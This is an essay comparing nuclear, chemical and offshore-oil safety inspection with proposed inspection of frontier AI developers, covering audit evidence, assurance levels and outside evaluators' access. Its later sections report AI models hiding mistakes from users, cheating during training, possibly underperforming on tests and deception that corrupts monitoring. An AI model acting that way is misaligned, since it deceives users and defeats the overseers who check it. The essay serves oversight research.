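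A poor evaluation can raise a company's insurance premiums as well as embarrass it. Members have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, which covers damage to plants and the cost of interrupted electricity supply. A company that lost its INPO membership would also find it harder to get insurance. Unlike Hartford, which employed its own boiler inspectors, NEIL relies on inspectors who answer to the companies it insures. Still, a collective insurer's losses presumably fall on all its members, so a carelessly run plant costs the others money even if the public never hears about it.

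The NRC backs up both, because it can fine a company or close its plant. The NRC and INPO keep a formal distance. Under procedures from 1990 that GAO described, the NRC's inspector at each plant had to read INPO's reports and record having done so, but couldn't keep copies or use the reports as a basis for regulatory action. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it expects the company to tell the NRC. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

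The NRC also relies on INPO's work. It cut back one type of team inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's evaluators saw early that the Philadelphia Electric Company was running Peach Bottom badly. In December 1984 they found that performance was declining and that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. The plant's managers believed headquarters might overrule them if they enforced high standards. INPO brought its next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5. The executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate wrote the chief executive a special letter about it. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and improved the rating to 4.

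On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. When the company then interviewed its staff, at least one person described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Others said they had seen operators play video games and fight with rubber bands and balls of paper.

Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that INPO's visitors had seen any of this. Six General Electric engineers exposed it. The utility had hired them in late 1986 to sit with the shifts and make the operators more professional. They told the utility's managers first, and when that achieved nothing they told the NRC. INPO's visitors had correctly diagnosed bad management, but the engineers caught the crew asleep because they were there every night. That is a good argument for embedding evaluators in AI developers, although Pate thought the operators' behaviour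 probably got worse because they resented the engineers so strongly.

The company resisted even after the shutdown. According to Pate, it blamed the operators for failures that began at headquarters, and it refused to show INPO the records of its interviews until he insisted. INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. In September the NRC's chairman gave the executives what a spokesman called the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from the chairman (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987).

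On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the company's board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for it. He also asked the company to share the letter with NEIL, the heads of the NRC and the plant's co-owners. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019).

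When he forwarded the letter to the NRC, Austin had told the agency that it raised "no new substantive issues". He wrote that the company had started two improvement programmes since 1985 and had reorganised its nuclear management a few months before the shutdown, but he accepted that none of these changes had worked.

The resignation is some evidence for Rees's optimism, since INPO took the case to the company's board. But 27 months passed between INPO's first warning in this series and the shutdown. In that time the company received the worst possible rating and its chief executive received several personal letters and a private visit, yet the plant still wasn't fit to run. INPO diagnosed the problem, but the company started to make serious changes only after the NRC had closed the plant. The NRC also handled the punishment. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*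 (Stello, 1988) put forward measures against both the company and the individual members of the shift crews.

### The bargain of secrecy

Pate marked his letter "private and confidential". Outsiders can follow the story in such detail only because a copy went to the NRC. INPO normally shows a plant's rating and report to the company that runs it and to NEIL. Members promise not to pass reports to outsiders, and they also try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits.

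INPO's reason is that evaluators depend on frank conversations with plant staff. A technician is less likely to tell an evaluator that his crew skips a step in a procedure if the admission could end up in a newspaper or a courtroom. INPO believes it would hear less and find fewer problems if outsiders could misuse its reports. This is plausible, though INPO also has an interest in sparing its members bad publicity.

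Critical Mass Energy Project, a group that wanted the public to see the safety information the NRC held, fought this secrecy for a decade. In June 1982 it asked the NRC for a long list of documents. That August the agency told the group that the documents it had found included INPO's reports on significant events at plants, the forerunners of today's event reports (NRC, 1982). The dispute was therefore about lessons from mishaps rather than plants' ratings.

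In 1984 the NRC refused to release the reports, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people demand documents from federal agencies. The NRC relied on an exemption for confidential business information. INPO had given it the reports voluntarily, on condition that it wouldn't release them without INPO's consent, according to Cowen, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC argued that disclosure would create antagonism and make its own work less effective. A district court twice ruled for the NRC, and appeal judges reversed the ruling both times, according to the Justice Department's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

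In August 1992 the full appeals court sided with the NRC. It held that the exemption protects any business information that a company gives the government voluntarily and wouldn't normally make public. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a summary of the ruling, notes that INPO had compiled the reports from candid comments by plant employees. In March 1993 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

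The ruling protects candour, but it also gives agencies and companies a way to avoid disclosure. Information that the government requires from a company gets less protection than information the company volunteers, so if an agency lets a company volunteer information that the agency could have required, the public is less likely to see it.

A year earlier, GAO had shown that the public could lose information when the NRC left warnings to INPO. The NRC can publish a notice when it spots a problem that might affect several plants. Of roughly 190 notices issued or considered over two years, it dropped about a dozen because INPO had already warned the industry. One of these would have described wrongly set relief valves at three plants, an error that could disable a safety system. The plants knew about the error, but people living nearby had no warning from the NRC. GAO recommended that the NRC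 publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done. It also acknowledged that companies' event reports to the NRC were public, so the public mostly missed the analysis and the warning that one plant's problem might affect others.

AI developers face the same trade-off, because outside testers also need staff to be candid. The nuclear compromise was to keep the industry inspectors' reports private while a public agency carried out its own inspections and published the results. Those public inspections make it easier to defend keeping the industry's reports secret.

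### Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC calculated that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any American reactor since Three Mile Island, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*. The plant stayed shut for more than two years. The NRC's public ratings for that quarter were all green, the best colour, so regular government inspection had failed to catch a serious danger.

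Outsiders can't easily judge whether INPO's evaluators did any better, because INPO doesn't publish what it told the plant's owner before the discovery. INPO gives a 5 to a plant whose safety margin has shrunk substantially, and it wrote in 2007 that no plant had received one for over a decade. Davis-Besse therefore didn't receive a 5 in the four and a half years before workers found the cavity. INPO may have rated it 3 or 4 and warned the owner sternly in private, or its evaluators may have missed the danger. Secrecy thus protects the inspectors as well as the plant, because the public can't find out how often the inspectors are wrong.

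INPO's response to the discovery is better documented, and it was quick. Within the year it issued a report telling every plant to discuss the case with all its nuclear managers and supervisors, regularly assess its own respect for safety, and investigate any abnormal reading that nobody could readily explain. Every American plant carried out the recommendations, and INPO's teams reviewed what each had done. In 2003 INPO started special visits to look for corrosion of this kind. It published principles for a strong safety culture in 2004 and added them to its performance objectives the following year, so evaluators now judge every plant against them. These are INPO's own claims about its work, but if they are accurate, a failure at one plant led to a new requirement for all plants within three years.

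### The start-ups that haven't joined

INPO's members have mostly been electricity companies with large conventional reactors. Dozens of newer companies now want to build smaller or more novel ones, and in April 2026 Camacho reported that several were reluctant to join. He looked at the nine companies in a government pilot programme, which aimed to have new reactors running by 4 July. Only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but didn't commit. The other four either didn't reply or didn't say what they planned.

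An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit fully, because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small commercial reactors. That is reasonable, since Aalo's plant might look nothing like the ones INPO knows, and INPO concedes that it developed around large reactors. Morris gave a less flattering explanation, saying that newcomers haven't seen how INPO improves a plant's reliability and are more likely to regard it as red tape. INPO's Jeff Place replied that preventing even a simple emergency shutdown saves a plant roughly $10 million in recovery costs.

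The reluctance may not last. INPO had already signed up eleven reactor suppliers to its programme, signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Many start-ups have only designs on paper, so an evaluator has little to watch.

Even so, the hostage argument is weaker for start-ups. An established company joins because it owns expensive plants that another company's accident could close. A start-up with no plant has much less to lose from other companies' accidents, but its own accident could still ruin the rest of the industry. The companies with the least reason to join may therefore be the ones the others most need as members. Similarly, a new AI developer with little revenue and no reputation might see inspection as a cost that mainly protects its larger rivals.

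The NRC's plans make this gap more worrying. Ho Nieh, its chairman, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections. NRC staff have asked the commissioners to approve a more streamlined inspection programme, partly in response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. If the start-ups stay out of INPO, they could get lighter government inspection without undergoing the private inspection that is supposed to justify it.

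INPO membership was never purely voluntary, because insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. An established company that left would have had to explain itself to its insurer, and the start-ups may eventually face the same pressure.

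## Does inspection make an industry safer?

Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse are only two plants, and neither shows whether American reactors are safer with INPO than they would have been without it. Answering that requires comparing inspected sites with similar sites that were not inspected. The best comparisons of this kind cover everyday injuries in workplaces such as factories, warehouses and nursing homes. They suggest that a visit from a government inspector prevents between 4% and 10% of injuries. The evidence for voluntary industry schemes is much weaker, and there is hardly any evidence on whether inspection prevents disasters.

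### Inspection by lottery

Ordinary inspection records can mislead about whether inspection improves safety. Inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces, so inspected sites look worse than others. They also tend to arrive just after a bad accident, and a site that has had a terrible year usually has a better one next, whether or not anyone visits.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems by randomly choosing some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), testimony to a congressional committee, describes how Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this random selection for a study in the journal Science. They paired each of 409 randomly inspected firms, all with one site and at least ten employees, with an uninspected firm of similar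 size in the same industry and region. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if inspections cause injuries.

After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than their partners, and their claims cost 26% less. The improvement lasted at least five years, the full length of the follow-up. Inspected firms were no more likely to close. Their employment was 2.7% higher than their partners', with a margin of error from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise, and sales could have fallen or risen by more than 8%.

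Levine called this the "gold standard" of evidence, but reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence of cause and effect "moderate". Their review has the same title as the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. The agency chose the inspected firms by lottery, but the researchers didn't know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm that the lottery had chosen. The reviewers still thought inspections explained at least part of the fall in injuries, because the inspected and comparison firms had followed similar trends beforehand.

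The same three researchers later found a true lottery for inspections at OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years than the others. OSHA visited 80% of those selected, which implies a 4% reduction at the workplaces it visited. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

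*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported a larger effect from the same programme, 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. About a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected anyway within three years. The 4% figure doesn't adjust for this, so it probably understates the effect of an inspection, which probably explains part of the gap. But the team had committed to the 4% calculation in advance, which makes it harder to dismiss. At about $3,400 a visit, OSHA paid between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, which looks like good value even at the top of that range. These figures exclude what employers spent on repairs.

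Other studies of the same programme have had mixed results. *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design* (Cave, Dieterle and colleagues, 2017) reported on a separate trial with 2,520 worksites, which an earlier contractor had begun for the Labor Department. The trial found no significant effect, but problems in carrying it out had left it with little power to detect one. The paper also compared worksites on either side of the injury rate that triggered an inspection, and again found no significant effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) also used this cutoff and did find fewer injuries. A 2013 Cochrane review, which pooled the research on safety enforcement, judged the evidence to be of low or very low quality, according to a summary from Temple University.

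The threat of punishment seems to matter a great deal. Emile Tompa led a review of research from 1990 to 2013 for Canada's Institute for Work & Health. His team found strong evidence that inspections ending in a citation or penalty reduce injuries, moderate evidence that inspections without penalties don't, and no evidence that advisory visits work. This is discouraging for any AI inspection body that could only give advice. But Tompa left open the possibility that longer and more thorough advice would help, and INPO's teams of 18 or more people give far more of it than a typical safety consultant does.

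### A code without penalties

Members of a safety scheme usually have fewer accidents than other firms, and the organisers usually credit the scheme. Levine explained to Congress why this is weak evidence that the scheme works. Suppose 100 firms with average injury rates adopt a safety method that has no effect. Two years later, by chance, some will have lower rates, some will have higher rates, and the rest will be unchanged. If the scheme admits only firms with below-average rates, all its members will be firms that improved by luck, and its records will show that they improved after adopting the method.

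The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a different problem in that it attracted some of the worst performers. American chemical makers created it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Their trade association required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

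King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked by looking at pollution from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted how much a plant of a given size and type would emit and compared this with what it did emit:

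relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

By this measure, companies that belonged at the start were dirtier than similar companies outside, and they then cleaned up more slowly. King and Lenox suggest that some firms joined to hide poor records, because membership made it harder for outsiders to tell a careful company from a careless one.

The evidence that members improved more slowly is weak. The difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, although that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members did. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so the programme may have pushed non-members to improve too. Still, the study shows fairly well that joining brought no visible benefit.

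The effect on accidents may be different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 304 serious accidents at American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 elsewhere. But if dangerous companies were more likely to join, that comparison makes the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, the researchers used legal pressure to cut certain air pollutants, which they expected to push firms to join without affecting their accidents. A firm that had to clean up anyway could join at little extra cost.

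With this correction, membership appeared to cut accidents by 69%, but it's hard to believe the effect was that large. The result was significant only by a lenient standard, and a simpler method of matching similar plants gave a reduction less than a quarter as big. The model's estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that members would have had 4.3 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants a year if they hadn't joined the programme, but 6.7 accidents linked to chemical processes or breaches of the programme's codes, which should be included in the 4.3. The programme may well have prevented some accidents, but these figures can't show how many.

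### Adding outside certifiers

The trade association eventually decided that self-assessment wasn't enough. It first tried to fix this in 1996 by having companies review one another. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how campaigners tested the programme's openness by phoning members' plants to ask about policies that members had promised to make public. In 1992 only 58% of the 192 plants responded, and of those only 17% answered all nine questions. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, two years into peer review, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to share the required information.

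From 2005 every member needed a certificate from an independent third party, renewable every three years. The change was close to a natural experiment on what outside checking adds to a voluntary code. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members and non-members before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. Certification had no statistically significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a study of emissions at 821 plants, found no discernible average effect on pollution either.

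Li and colleagues suggested in their earlier paper that plants were already taking safety seriously for their own sake, which left certifiers little to improve. They also found no sign that membership itself reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010, so any early benefit had probably faded or spread to the rest of the industry. Another explanation is that the certifiers checked the wrong thing. They examined management practices, and the original codes had told companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much. A company could meet that requirement by using less office paper. A certifier can honestly confirm that such a company has a policy, a target and regular meetings about both, even though its reactors may be no safer.

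Andrew King was more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a government report that credited his work with Lenox for helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He also argued that successful schemes need both impartial checks and outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The certification results are more consistent with that view than with the claim that the programme had been fixed, since the certifiers added a check but little outside pressure.

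### What the nuclear numbers can show

In 1980, American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced. That rose to 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. A typical reactor shut down unexpectedly several times a year in the early 1980s, but by 2000 most did so less than once a year. INPO began work in 1979, so the timing is consistent with inspection having helped.

The timing also fits several other explanations. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered changes to control rooms, training and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. Many reactors were new in 1980, and their crews got better with practice. In the late 1990s some states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep plants running. About a dozen reactors also closed permanently between 1989 and 1998, several of them after years of trouble.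 A closure can raise the average even if no other plant changes. If nine reactors run at 80% of capacity and one at 40%, the average is 76%, and closing the weakest one raises it to 80%.

Nobody can separate these causes by comparing members with non-members, because every company with a commercial plant joined INPO. King and Lenox note that Rees, who considered INPO highly successful, pointed to conditions in the nuclear industry that the chemical industry lacked: there were few companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC acted as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His close study of how INPO works is good evidence that it changed what companies did, but can't show how many accidents it prevented.

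Output is also a poor measure of safety. A plant that postpones an inspection shutdown produces more electricity, and Davis-Besse was generating power while acid corroded its reactor lid.

### The oil industry builds something else

On 20 April 2010 a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and killed 11 workers. The following January the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling proposed that the oil industry create a "self-policing entity like INPO", the nuclear industry's body, to supplement government oversight, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported. The commission wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which writes many of the industry's technical standards but is also its main lobbyist. Nuclear companies likewise lobby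 through an organisation separate from INPO.

The industry instead put its new body, the Center for Offshore Safety, inside the Institute. The Center publishes audit guides, shares lessons from incidents and certifies companies' safety management systems, all from the Institute's website. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, called for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role. The Academies suggested making the Center independent and requiring every company working offshore to join, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization* (2016). In Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, the director pointed to new audit tools, yearly safety indicators and a self-assessment tool for companies, none of which would have made the Center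 more independent.

*Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), a post for the Petroleum Institute, reported excellent early results for the Center: in 2013, its members had no deaths, no loss of well control and no large oil spills in the Gulf. But these were the members' own figures for one year, with no comparison group. Bud's Offshore Energy, an industry blog, credits the Center with strengthening companies' management systems and spreading good practice, but says that voluntary reporting has left its data too incomplete to show how safe the industry is.

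Federal rules have since required outside audits of every operator's safety management system, normally every three years. *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis*, from the federal offshore safety regulator, BSEE, found more deficiencies at companies with older platforms in shallow water than at those with newer deepwater operations. That helps the regulator decide where to look, although the Deepwater Horizon was drilling in deep water. After the next round of audits, BSEE's *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024) still recommended rule changes to close gaps in how these systems performed. The National Academies' *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Offshore Safety and Environmental Management Systems* had already warned that audits alone "are not sufficient to improve safety". It called for government inspectors to stay on a platform long enough to watch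 several kinds of work.

### Counting disasters that haven't happened

Randal Luthi, who ran the government's offshore agency until 2009, rejected the commission's view that the whole industry had a problem. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel* reports his argument that companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf without a similar accident. But one disaster in 43,000 wells is consistent with a true risk anywhere from about one in 7,700 to one in 1.7 million, so this record wouldn't show whether inspectors had halved the risk or doubled it.

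Waiting for more data takes far too long. Suppose an industry has had one disaster a decade on average and then brings in inspectors. If disasters strike independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none over a given period is:

chance of no disaster = e^(−disasters per year × years)

At the old rate, the industry would have a 5% chance of going thirty years without a disaster, so by the usual statistical standard it would need thirty such years before anyone could conclude that the risk had fallen. Even if inspectors had halved the risk, the industry would have only a 22% chance of going that long without a disaster. Frontier AI companies replace their models every few months, so the systems under inspection would have changed greatly long before the thirty years were over.

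Counting smaller accidents is quicker than waiting for catastrophes, but the two may have different causes. When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, company executives were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Habits that prevent falls on stairs don't necessarily prevent a well blowout. The injury studies therefore provide little evidence about how much inspection would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. They do show that inspectors with the power to penalise can change what happens at a site after they leave.

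The lesson from Responsible Care probably carries over better to AI, because it concerns companies' motives rather than the type of accident. A careless company gains from joining a scheme without penalties as long as outsiders can't tell that it is careless. King and Lenox detected this problem because chemical plants had to report their emissions every year. When the harm is a rare disaster, a careless company can look the same as a careful one for decades.

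Near misses offer more data, if they are counted consistently. Levine recalled that the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. The factories probably hadn't become twice as dangerous. Similarly, an AI developer's reported incidents might jump in the first year of inspection because inspectors got it to record more of them. California's claim that OpenAI had 80 loss-of-control incidents doesn't by itself show that OpenAI is more dangerous than a rival that keeps worse records.

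There are too few frontier developers to repeat the California study with whole companies. But each developer runs many training runs, tests and internal deployments, and an inspection body could choose by lottery which of these to inspect fully. Outsiders could then count safeguard failures in both groups. Inspected teams would pass on lessons to other teams, which would make inspection look less useful than it was, as happened when OSHA visited workplaces that its lottery had not selected. The experiment would still measure only everyday failures, but it could produce results within months.

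Inspectors can also be tested. A developer could plant a known fault, such as a monitoring system that silently ignores one type of alarm, and outsiders could record whether the inspectors found it. Boiler insurers could have done the same with a cracked lap joint, and learned before the Brockton explosion that their inspectors couldn't see such cracks.

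## What would inspectors examine at an AI developer?

An inspector at an AI developer would have to examine the company as well as its models. A careless company can release a model that behaves well, just as the Peach Bottom nuclear plant could generate electricity while its operators slept.

### The evidence an inspector needs

The most obvious thing to inspect is the model. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called **checkpoints**, at intervals during training. An inspector can test several checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared, which helps explain what caused it. Most other evidence concerns what people at the company did.

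| What the inspector examines | Evidence she needs | A fault she might find |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkpoints | Working copies from several stages of training, with and without safeguards | A dangerous ability that the safeguards normally block |
| Training records | Samples of the training data, the practice tasks and the rules for rewarding the model | A reward that encouraged cheating |
| Test results | Questions, settings and full transcripts, plus enough access to rerun some tests | A company that reported only its best results |
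| Monitoring logs | What AI agents did inside the company, which alarms went off and how staff responded | Alarms that nobody read |
| Security controls | Who can copy the weights, and the results of practice break-ins | A former employee who still has access |
| Incident files | The first report, the timeline, the cause and the repair | The same failure a second time |
| Decision records | Release checklists, minutes and exceptions to the rules | A release that skipped a required test |
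| Staff interviews | Private conversations with people in several teams | A rule that everyone ignores |

Inspectors would learn most by comparing test results, monitoring logs, decision records and interviews with staff. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises that nobody will use a new model inside the company until it has passed a test of its hacking ability. The company shows the inspector a pass dated 3 March. She reruns part of the test on the same checkpoint and gets a similar score, so the reported result seems accurate. But the monitoring logs show that engineers have been using the model to write code since 20 February. The decision records contain no exception, and an engineer tells her privately that teams always start early because the test takes two weeks. The company broke its promise even though it reported the test result accurately. Since the staff ignored the rule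 to avoid the wait, a faster test might help more than a stricter rule.

Training records can explain behaviour that a test of the finished model might miss. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training for later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, an article on the Russian news site The Geek. A tester who later caught the model hiding a mistake could not have traced that behaviour to those instructions.

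Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and inspectors can read this "chain of thought". METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, used software to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't deliberately doing badly on tests. Inspectors need to check for this because a model that hides its abilities looks safer than it is.

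Developers reasonably object to handing all this over, since it includes nearly everything a rival or spy would want. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored company computers, or having them read the most sensitive material on the premises. They also want test environments that the developer can't watch, because a company that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

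### Why testing the released model isn't enough

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints before release. These tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but developers often keep changing the safeguards until just before release. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

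Testers who see only released models also miss the ones a company keeps internal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were using unreleased models to speed up their own research.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit whose conclusions are correct for the part it examined but wrong for the company as a whole. Inspectors could make this error by examining only the best-behaved model. A developer may also run research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with far wider permissions than the public product. Inspectors would learn little about these from a careful audit of the public product.

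An audit goes out of date if engineers loosen a filter or give the model a new tool the next day. Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request but carry it out when other software splits it into harmless-looking steps.

Safeguards on the public service are of little use if the weights are badly guarded, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have had AI research secrets stolen.

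Drawing on its own work, METR similarly argues in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at release. METR was praising its own project to its supporters, but the argument holds up because a release test comes too late to catch harm from a model that staff have already been using for months.

### Four levels of assurance

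Two audits may both conclude that a company is safe even if one took three weeks and the other took three years. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 so that readers would know how much the auditors saw, and therefore what they could have missed.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they can detect | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; hidden systems |
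| 2: moderate | At least several months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use and decisions; staff | Sloppiness; selective reporting of test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, including their weights, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered chips |
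| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, physical checks on chips and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At level 1 they largely believe what the company tells them. At level 2 they rerun a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but still assume the company isn't trying to deceive them. At level 3 they mostly stop assuming this, and someone other than the company must pay them. At level 4 several independently chosen teams check the same company, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing.

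Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimated, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a frontier developer, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Level 3 looked very difficult in January and level 4 looked impossible, but Brundage and colleagues suggested that both might be feasible by the end of 2027 if investment began soon.

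Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all assess AI companies, so they had some reason to favour deeper audits. But the paper also puts the best practice of the time at level 1, which makes their own work look modest.

### What developers have let inspectors see

METR's earliest reviews of Anthropic's safety reports relied mainly on what the company chose to share. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The section on AI automating research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs that research was speeding up, and a staff survey. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other collaborations, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated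 R&D" section* (2026).

METR then tried assessing several companies at once. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

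1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought.
2. Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR sorted the evidence as a detective might: whether agents had the means to do harm, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them.
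4. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which confidential facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote one public report, which the companies saw a week early but couldn't veto.

A company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR offered this option to keep good relations with the companies, and this may have helped persuade four competitors to take part. But it means readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew because it disliked what METR found.

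Anthropic and OpenAI have promised much more than this. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did, and it is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third get access similar to an employee's. Evaluators in the second and third tiers also have more freedom to publish.

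Only METR is in the third tier. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. In the first tier, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

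OpenAI took a different approach. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, each with a specific task:

- **Apollo Research**, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, will send six people for four months. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for working against their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
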